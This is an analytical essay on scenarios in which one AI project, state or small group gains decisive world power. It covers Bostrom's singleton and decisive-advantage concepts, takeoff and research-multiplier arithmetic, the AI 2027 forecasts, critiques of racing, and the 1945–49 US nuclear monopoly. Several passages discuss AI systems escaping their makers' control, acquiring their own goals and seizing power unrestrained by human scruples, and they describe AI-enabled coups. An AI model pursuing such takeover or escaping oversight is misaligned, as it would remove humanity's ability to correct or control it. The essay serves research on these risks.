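# Scenarios in which one AI project gains decisive power

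## What it means for one AI project to dominate

A small number of companies and states build the most capable AI systems. Ordinarily, the leader gains customers and prestige, and the others catch up. Since 2014, philosophers, forecasters and former employees of AI companies have described scenarios in which one project instead gets so far ahead that no rival can restrain it, and whoever controls it can dictate terms to everyone else. Nothing like this has happened yet, so the scenarios are based on technical trends, history and theories of how states behave. They also share a vocabulary, some of it fairly precise.

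### Projects, leads and takeoffs

An AI project is a company, a state programme or a joint effort that builds frontier AI (the most capable systems of its day) under one chain of command. Many of the people working on it may be employed by other firms, but one authority can stop the whole project. The American AI industry is not a project because nobody can tell all of it to stop. It would become one if the US government merged the companies under one command.

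A project's lead is the time a rival needs to reach the project's present capability, even if the project has advanced further by then. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the competitors of a fictional leading company are three to nine months behind. Measuring a lead in months avoids the need to agree on a scale of capability, but it doesn't show how large the capability gap is, because that depends on how fast the projects are advancing.

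Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether a takeoff is called fast or slow depends on how long it takes, not when it begins. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried to define "far exceeds" more precisely. Under their definition, the system's margin over the best human professional must be about twice the best professional's margin over the median one at every cognitive task.

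An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that improve AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next. Eli Lifland describes this loop in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario. Human researchers could in principle make the same progress without the loop, but much more slowly. Three stages separate an AI as good as the best human coder from superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that humans working alone with a fixed stock of computers would need about 4, 19 and 95 years, respectively, to complete them. With AI systems doing the research, their median for all three together is about one year.

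Whether the loop would run that fast is contested. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, examines two obstacles. A fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments a project can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks plausible workarounds exist.

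The research multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability out of the same computing power. At a multiplier of 1.5, a project makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting, so making one part faster speeds up the whole by less. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, but they arrive at a multiplier of only 5.

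The multiplier also leaves out progress from buying more computers. AI Futures Project attributes about half of current progress to algorithms, so a multiplier of 3 would only double the overall pace if the contribution from computing stayed the same. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a threefold speed-up in a different sense. It counts algorithms and computing power together, so a year of 2018–2024 progress would happen every four months.

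Institutions do not speed up along with the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a twentieth century that runs ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A government that needs a year to pass a law could pass about one during a one-year takeoff.

### Holding an advantage and ruling the world

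The two terms for the most extreme of these scenarios come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One of them, "decisive strategic advantage", is from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

A reader of Grace's summary offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples on a smaller scale, since each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease, hostages and local allies accounted for much of their success. But allies and immunity to disease count as "other" advantages, so the objection does not settle whether the Spaniards had a decisive advantage. It does suggest that such an advantage would be hard to recognise beforehand.

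The advantage also depends on how strong the opposition is. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Someone also has to hold the advantage. Grace notes that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

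Bostrom's other term, "singleton", is older. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. So would a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else, if it coordinated the whole world's behaviour tightly enough. A singleton can contain any number of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does.

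A decisive strategic advantage is something an actor has, whereas a singleton is a way the world is arranged, so either can exist without the other. An actor may hold the advantage and not use it, as the United States arguably did during its nuclear monopoly after 1945. It may be unwilling to accept the losses, have moral objections, or fail to realise how strong it is.

A singleton can arise by agreement. Bostrom expects that support for one could grow if problems that only global coordination can solve became more pressing, and he observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. After some disaster, for example, the great powers could give a common body the sole right to train large AI systems and the means to enforce that right against any of them, even if none of them was ahead when they signed. The distinction between a singleton and a decisive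 advantage would then blur, since a body that can put down every challenge has something very like a decisive advantage over its own members. But a treaty would skip the stage in which one party has the advantage over the others and can choose what to do with it.

That choice matters because a singleton might be permanent. When a single state goes bad, people emigrate, neighbours overtake it, and better-run countries serve as models for reform. Bostrom points out that none of this would happen under a bad singleton. He still thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

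### Over whom?

"Dominance" in this literature can mean that one company dominates other companies, that one state dominates other states, or that a few people control their own state. Authors often shift between these meanings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, warns of a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence", which could be a company, a state or a few people.

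One firm could win nine tenths of the world's AI customers without giving its home country much advantage over other countries, if foreign firms can copy its models within weeks. Nobody would have seized the state either, as long as the courts and the tax office carried on as before.

If three companies in one country are equally advanced and two years ahead of everyone abroad, that country may be far more powerful than other countries. But none of the three companies dominates the other two, and the government can still lose the next election.

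The president of a moderately powerful country might buy AI systems from abroad and use them to do the work of the police, the army and the civil service. He would no longer need the consent of the people who used to do that work. Neighbouring countries would be as strong as before, and no AI company would have gained an advantage over its rivals.

The president's case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people illegitimately seize a state, using AI in place of the human cooperation they would otherwise need. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes this from the growth of a company whose intelligence analysis and cyberweapons come to rival a state's. In its example of a coup, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and begin to use it for their own ends. There may be no recognisable coup. Qureshi reports the view of Rose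 Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, that extreme concentration of power could happen without a dramatic end to democracy, as an elite with powerful AI works around the checks that used to bind it.

It is already common for a few people to rule their own state, and they have not needed to dominate other states to do so. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns even 1%.

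People still conflate these kinds of dominance because one can lead to another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm with a grip on its market can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it. The study also distinguishes how companies and states exercise power. A dominant firm sets a price, whereas a state with a near-monopoly on some essential input can refuse an export licence. A scenario in which a company's lead becomes its country's dominance therefore needs an account of how corporate power turned into state power.

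### Four questions for every scenario

The scenarios start from different years and different actors, so comparing them requires asking the same things of each.

A project's lead may build up gradually as a small edge reinforces itself, or it may open within months. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists both routes. The source of the lead also matters, because an algorithm is much easier for rivals to steal than a data centre.

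Outsiders may not know that a project is ahead, because a company can run its best system internally for some time before selling it, and they then judge the company by an older product. Governments may also fail to look. Grace lists Bostrom's reasons for thinking that they might miss a project on the verge of takeoff, including that it could be secret from the start and that firms and academics might resist the idea that their research is dangerous.

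Scenarios differ in whether anyone takes the project over or slows it down. Nationalisation here means state ownership or command. In its "soft" form, the state gains control through contracts, stakes, orders or vetoes without owning the project. The question of a takeover arises because the likely leaders are private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

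Grace borrows Bostrom's distinction between the group that builds an AI system and the group that decides what happens to it, which helps clarify who holds power after one project dominates. The two groups can differ enormously in size. For example, thousands of engineers may work for a committee of ten. In some scenarios no human holds power at the end, because the AI systems have acquired their own goals and nobody can stop them.

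### What a scenario can establish

A scenario is a story with dates. A good one shows that each step could follow from the one before, given its assumptions, but it cannot show that the whole path is likely. If ten steps are each 80% likely given the earlier ones, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time. Lifland concedes in the interview with AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says his team chose detail because it gives other people something specific to disagree with. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems have in *AI 2027*.

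An author also can't get around this by always writing down the most likely next event. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance each month. The most likely story for any given month leaves it out, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is about two in three, if the months are independent. A story made up of the most likely months would therefore be much too calm. Lifland suspects that his own team should have included more strange events.

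Writing out a scenario can expose difficulties that an abstract argument might never reveal. The *AI 2027* team tried for a while to write an ending in which the world slows down long enough to make AI safe, even if that takes more than two or three months, but they had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them. This is weak evidence, since it depends on what a handful of people could imagine.

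Probabilities for these scenarios have to come from other sources. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a model to estimate a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. These estimates depend on the model's parameters. A scenario and a forecast can also differ within a single project. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's accompanying forecast is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

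## Bostrom's question: would the leading project pull away?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future, and whether it would then do so. His answer to the first question depends mainly on how long a takeoff lasts and how much time separates the leading projects when it begins.

### Takeoff time against typical lags

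If the takeoff lasts a week, a project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence before its closest rival's takeoff has begun, but the same lead matters little if the takeoff lasts thirty years. *Superintelligence 6*, the previous instalment of Grace's reading group, summarises Bostrom's three categories. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

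Bostrom used past technologies to estimate the gap between projects. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed it, and Europeans mastered porcelain over a thousand years after the Chinese did. Knowledge spreads faster now, and for six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, he gives very approximate gaps of one month to five years.

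| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb don't match the dates beside them. They do fit the first Soviet test of a two-stage weapon, in November 1955. The 1953 device had a simpler design.)

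All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concludes that two projects would almost certainly not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would go through a slow one at the same time, and that either could happen in a moderate takeoff. Six races between the same two superpowers are weak evidence for how far apart AI companies will be. In many of these races, the laggard also had help from spies and published research, so the gaps already reflect some copying.

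Bostrom expects some lag to remain even if surveillance improves, because a rival that watches the leader closely may still need many months to switch to the leader's approach. One reader in Grace's group questioned this, since a government that could read the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers.

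Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart. Bostrom compares them to cyclists on a steep hill. When the leader reaches the top and starts downhill, the gap grows even though the other cyclist is riding as well as before.

Bostrom's worked example is a takeoff that lasts a year. A project needs nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It needs three more months to reach strong superintelligence, which exceeds the combined capability of human civilisation. The leader starts its takeoff six months before the other project. When the leader finishes, the other project is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. He thinks the leader could then disable its competitors and make its position permanent.

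The follower in this example takes as long over each stage as the leader did, and it is never more than six months behind. It loses because so much of the gain in capability comes in the last three months. If progress slowed at high levels of capability instead of speeding up, the same six months might not matter.

The speed of the takeoff is only one factor in whether the leading project would pull away. Grace's summary also lists how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or expropriate the winner, and whether being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. Loyalty also matters, because large organisations waste effort when their employees have aims of their own, and a rival can bribe or poach the unhappy ones. Bostrom points out that the parts of an AI system need not have separate aims, so a project that ran on AI labour could grow large and still keep its secrets. A project that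 still employs thousands of people would not have that benefit yet.

### What six months can add

Bostrom's two projects move at the same speed when they reach the same stage. Now suppose that the leader's AI speeds up its research much more than the follower's does. Give the leader a research multiplier of 10 and the follower a multiplier of 2. In six months the leader makes 60 months of ordinary algorithmic progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap between them grows by

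(10 − 2) × 6 = 48 months.

Four years of ordinary progress have opened up in half a year, on top of whatever gap there was before.

That number covers only progress in algorithms. If algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, as the AI Futures Project assumes, and both projects keep buying computers at the usual pace, the gap in overall progress grows by about 24 months.

The time a follower needs to cover those 48 months of progress depends on its own multiplier. It would take 24 months at a multiplier of 2, but less than five at a multiplier of 10. If the follower's multiplier rises just as the leader's did at the same level of capability, the follower stays exactly as many calendar months behind as it was at the start. The lead grows in calendar time only if something, such as a shortage of computers, keeps the follower slower than the leader was at that level.

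Publication and leaks shrink the gap directly. If half of the leader's advances reach the follower, and none duplicate the follower's own, the follower gains 30 months of progress in addition to its own 12, and the gap grows by only 18 months. If four fifths of the advances reach the follower, the gap doesn't grow.

Theft closes the gap more abruptly. If the follower steals the leader's best system and the code behind it after three months, it erases the gap of 24 months of progress that has built up by then. If it also has enough computers to run the system as the leader does, it gains the multiplier of 10, and the gap stays closed. If it needs two months to get the stolen system working, the leader will have made another 20 months of progress.

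A follower might instead copy each product three months after the leader finishes it, so its lag would stay at three months however high the leader's multiplier went. But at a multiplier of 10, the leader would make 30 months of ordinary progress in that time. Two projects can therefore be only months apart when one is far more capable, which is also Bostrom's point about the cyclists.

### How large a project, and who would notice

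Bostrom was unsure how big the winning project would be. He thought other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain into a computer, would need an industry or a national programme. AI might need the same. But if most of the earlier work was public and the last missing idea was simple, a small team could supply it, and he did not rule out a lone hacker.

A lone hacker now seems unlikely to gain decisive power through AI. Large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego (2026) in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a study for the think tank Chatham House. A small team might still find a better algorithm, but it would probably need somebody else's data centre to make full use of it.

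Bostrom uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate the difference between the people who build a project and those who control it. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction or running the buildings. In his account, the scientists answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. Hardly any of those voters knew the project existed, so they had little control over it while the work was going on.

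Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. A powerful state might also try to take over foreign projects by theft, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy one that it could not acquire. A state could do these things only if it noticed the project, and in 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for such projects, presumably because almost everyone believed that superintelligence was far off.

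Watching the leading project is much easier than watching every project. An agency could follow the few best-funded projects and trace the main researchers through their papers, degrees and conference talks. To stop all such work, it would also have to find small projects posing as ordinary software companies, which only skilled people reading the code could identify. A reader of Grace's summary concluded that a government will find it easier to stay ahead of small teams with its own project than to ban them, and that this encourages an arms race.

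Bostrom thought AI would be especially hard to monitor because research on it required only a personal computer. That is no longer true of frontier systems, which need large data centres that are hard to hide. But an agency cannot tell from seeing a data centre which algorithms it runs or how well they work.

Officials also may not believe what they learn. To get the Manhattan Project started, the physicist Leo Szilard had to go through a colleague to get Albert Einstein's signature on a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt still doubted that the bomb would work when the project had reached full size. Bostrom suggests that officials could be harder to convince about AI if the subject became a political or religious taboo or gained a reputation for hype, as it had in the two periods of disappointment known as the AI winters.

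States could avoid the race by building the system together. The International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider show that big joint projects can succeed, but their members mostly wanted to share the cost, and neither project would have given one member power over the others. A country that thought it could win alone might refuse to join, and one that joined might use the shared insights in a secret project at home. The same reader of Grace's summary observed that cheating on a nuclear agreement takes reactors and fissile material, whereas cheating on an AI agreement might take only a few thumb drives. Data centres are expensive, which weakens this contrast, but a state that already has the computers needs only the ideas.

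A state may reject even a generous offer to share technology if it mistrusts the state making it. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan proposed to share the results of his missile-defence programme with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev thought the offer was a trick, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Allies find sharing somewhat easier, but not always. The United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally against Germany. Bostrom infers that partners in a project of this importance might need to have built a close relationship beforehand.

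### Would the winner use its advantage?

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to rule the world, partly because a nuclear war of conquest would have done appalling harm. Bostrom lists several things that restrain human organisations and considers whether each would also restrain an AI.

People value additional resources less as they get more of them, so a state will not usually stake all its territory on a ten per cent chance of getting ten times as much. An AI might have a goal for which twice the resources are always twice as good, and it would then accept gambles that a government would refuse.

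People also don't always try to get as much as they can. Sometimes they settle for what is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or behave as they think a president or a general should. An AI need not have any of these habits. People are often unsure, too, how a seizure of power would turn out. Revolutions tend to disappoint those who start them, which makes others wary of irreversible steps that nobody has tried before. A superintelligence might foresee the result more clearly.

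People who seize power together also have reason to distrust one another. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred in which sixty seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the remaining fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that was a single agent with one set of aims would not have this problem.

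The last item, cost, falls as superiority grows, for humans as well as for AI. If a country could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, a first strike would be much more tempting than it was in 1945. The country might even persuade foreign populations to give up their weapons voluntarily. If its aim was to create a fair and effective world government, Bostrom isn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

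Most of this shows only that an AI might lack human restraints, not that it would. The outcome depends on the AI's goals. The point about accomplices also assumes one unified agent, but a project may run many copies of several systems. Some of the reasoning applies equally to people who control an obedient AI. They would keep their scruples, but they would need fewer accomplices and sacrifice less to succeed.

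### The argument that followers stay close

Many people who reject Bostrom's conclusion doubt that one project would get far enough ahead in the first place. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest note to Grace's summary, argues that new technologies usually spread. He expects the rest of the world to catch up because a small group with a better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size, and because the group normally earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself.

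Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that the team would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal or overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it seize theirs.

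The required jump is smaller than it was in 2014 because budgets have grown. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends $100 billion needs only a 100-fold jump. This does not refute Christiano, whose argument was about small groups, but the industry's growth has closed part of the gap that he thought a sudden breakthrough would have to cover.

Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years in AI research, doubted that such breakthroughs exist. Grace quotes him recalling that he never saw one reasonable choice of overall design do hugely better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more. If he is right, a leader's advantage will usually consist of many small improvements, most of which rivals can find for themselves, rather than a single secret that transforms the whole field.

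In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) granted Christiano's picture of the future, a period like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had a lead in war of at least 400 Elo points over the entire world of thirty years earlier. Elo is a scale for ranking chess players, and a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. As an example of how fast military technology changed, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He offered the claim as an armchair judgement, and it probably overstates the later side's advantage, because a German army of 1939 sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts. But if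 thirty years was enough then, and everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

Kokotajlo imagined projects that all draw on a common stock of public ideas, while each also keeps some ideas to itself. The project with the most private ideas is ahead of every other, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, since people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also did not expect the leader to have to sell its secrets for cash. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company was covering the losses.

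One of his figures is wrong under his own assumptions. He described a scenario in which the lead narrows to six months and equated this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying six months by 10 and by 100 gives 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is far below thirty years.

He found a bigger mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If all projects keep everything secret, they are like two cars that accelerate along the same road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, both projects share most of the acceleration, and the gap in time shrinks. If the leader has three years' worth of private ideas and public research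 then speeds everyone up tenfold, the follower can make the same discoveries in under four months.

The 48-month calculation instead assumes that the leader keeps almost all of its acceleration to itself. If public tools raised the follower's multiplier from 2 to 9, the gap would grow by six months over a six-month period. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics is about how much of the acceleration the leader would keep to itself.

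Kokotajlo still gave the conclusion some credence, though the review gives no new percentage. He thought a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain decisive power. He reported that Christiano accepted this could happen with a major country, which could pull ahead and win a war, but not with a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could capture it through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some skulduggery.

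### Why a rival slightly behind may be able to resist

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a project that pulled ahead could dominate the others. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They accept that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems, but this doesn't mean that every lead in capability would be decisive. For example, an AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29.

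Part of their reason is that military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons. They draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that gains in AI will quickly lead to military dominance. A better drone design is of limited use until factories have built the drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. A nuclear-armed country with somewhat older AI also still has its missiles. The leader would need to neutralise them or make far better strategic decisions than its opponent, which would probably require a very large lead.

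The follower can meanwhile try to shorten the lead. If the leader sells access to its model, the follower can train its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. It can also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They think quick fixes are very unlikely to get a company to level 4 or 5 within a few months. As a last resort, a state that feared subjugation could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

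They say none of this is conclusive. AI might improve its owner's defences faster than it helps attackers, and states might be unwilling to launch an attack that risked war. An obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion would carry the leader from level 29 to level 60 before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no human group has the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to want the race, but it gives much less support to the claim that rivals could resist, because an AI that had escaped its makers' control might hold a decisive advantage over all of them. Bostrom had already warned that the power would lie first of all with the system itself.

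Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their wider case against racing with a game between two states. On the view they oppose, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the advantage is doubtful. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

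Strictly speaking, they are right, since a state whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice in their table. Their conclusion must therefore depend on a claim outside the table, that a state can influence whether its rival races through its own restraint, agreements or deterrence. They argue for that claim at length and warn readers not to put weight on the exact numbers.

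### What the present industry can tell us

In 2025 a good deal of knowledge was still moving between projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers were changing jobs between leading companies and countries, and that many frontier models were "open-weight", so anyone could download them. They also cite work by Brundage and Werner suggesting that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. All of this helps projects close behind the leader, but that could change quickly if the leading projects stopped publishing and selling their best work, as Kokotajlo expected them to do early in a takeoff.

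Bego goes further and argues that the industry may become multipolar, with more countries able to compete. She points to a boom in military AI, closer ties between technology companies and their governments, and a widespread wish not to depend on American or Chinese suppliers. She also thinks a fall in the value of AI companies could shift money from the most expensive models to cheaper, open ones. Smaller countries would then have a better chance of competing, because they could focus on spreading and applying AI instead of building the most capable system.

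This is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it may appear, because a country can win a sizeable share of the market for drone software and remain years behind at the frontier. Bego writes that the United States and China are still firmly in the lead in frontier AI, with most of the research, talent and computing power. By one estimate she cites, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025. That is more than twice the total for 2024, but about a fortieth of what the large American companies spent on AI infrastructure that year.

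Her study also leaves AGI out and assumes fairly steady technical progress, partly because of what she calls an emerging consensus that AGI is hypothetical and at least several years away. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence, April 2028, was only two years away when she published. Whoever is right, a forecast that assumes steady progress cannot show how the gaps between projects would change if progress suddenly sped up.

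Comparisons between public models have a different limitation, because they measure the gap between release dates rather than completion dates. A leader might finish a model in January and release it in October, while a rival finishes an equally good one in November and releases it in February. The public would see a lag of four months, although the rival was ten months behind. If the rival had held its model back longer than the leader did, the public record would have exaggerated its lag instead.

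Publications can give a false picture of who is ahead when an invention, like an algorithm, needs no factory. This happened in modern cryptography. Academic researchers published two of its main ideas, the Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the RSA scheme, in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom notes that cryptographers working for the British government had known both since the early 1970s.

A private research multiplier would be even harder to see from outside. A company whose AI had begun to speed up its research could keep releasing models at the usual pace. To find out that its lead was growing, outsiders would then need access to the company's internal systems or information from someone who worked with those systems.

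## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. For most of that time it had very few. Writers on AI often cite these four years as the clearest case of a decisive advantage that its owner chose not to use, but whether the United States could have dictated terms to the world depends on how many bombs it had.

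### Bombs, bombers and crews

The Department of Energy (1993) gives these official figures:

| Year | Bombs in stock | Built that year | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |

The whole stockpile of 1949 had less than a third of the explosive power of one hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by an American environmental group, gives higher counts of 32 bombs for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Timing may explain part of the difference. Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* dates the count of 13 to the end of June 1947, whereas NRDC appears to count at the end of each year.

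Production was slow at first because the wartime bombs were laborious to make and some parts were scarce, including the explosive castings and the initiators that start the chain reaction. For a time, technical problems seemed likely to force part of Hanford, the plutonium plant, to close. Tests in the spring of 1948 proved a design that got 75% more yield from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark 4, followed in March 1949.

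Delivering the bombs was also difficult. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly and the Berlin crisis, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry an atomic bomb between 1946 and mid-1948. They all belonged to one group in New Mexico and needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble a bomb, and all the crews together could get two ready per day. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. On half of the 303 runs, the bombers missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to have destroyed the target.

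### What the bombs could have done

American planners expected to lose the opening months of any war with the Soviet Union. The Red Army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. The United States had the equivalent of two divisions in Germany, both on occupation duty. NSC 20/4, a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, estimated that the Soviets could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Allied troops would therefore retreat to places such as Britain and the Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet cities. The planners did not expect bombing alone to win the war. The United States would still have to raise a large army and either retake Europe or threaten Russia directly.

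The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the Trojan war plan in January 1949. It called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 cities. By either count, the United States had fewer bombs than that in 1948. The Air Force meant to drop them in about 30 days, but assembly alone would have taken more than two months at the mid-1948 rate.

In May 1949 a committee of officers from the three services estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and kill as many as 2.7 million people (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee did not think this would make the Soviet government capitulate, and it expected most of the population to become more willing to fight. The Red Army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would weaken it later.

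Even these modest results depended on generous assumptions. Harmon's committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, although LeMay's crews had missed by more than three times that distance. The committee still wanted the bombs used early in any war, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly.

### What each side knew

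Soviet intelligence learned of the bomb while it was still a proposal. A source in London passed on British plans in 1941. The next year, the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which suggested that the work had become secret. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Stalin had therefore known about the project for years when Truman mentioned a new weapon to him at Potsdam in July 1945. Truman had received his first full briefing only that April, after he became president.

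Few American officials knew how many bombs they had. In a 1949 speech quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that had put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked whether the number was five, fifty or five hundred. In 1947, military planners assumed they would have 100 to 200 bombs, when the official count was 13. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947. The estimated requirement was about 400 bombs. The historian Vojtech Mastny thinks Soviet spies had a reasonably accurate figure. If so, Stalin may have known the size of the American arsenal better than the officers planning to use it.

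The Soviet government did not announce its test. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists traced the dust to an atomic explosion, and Truman told the public on 23 September.

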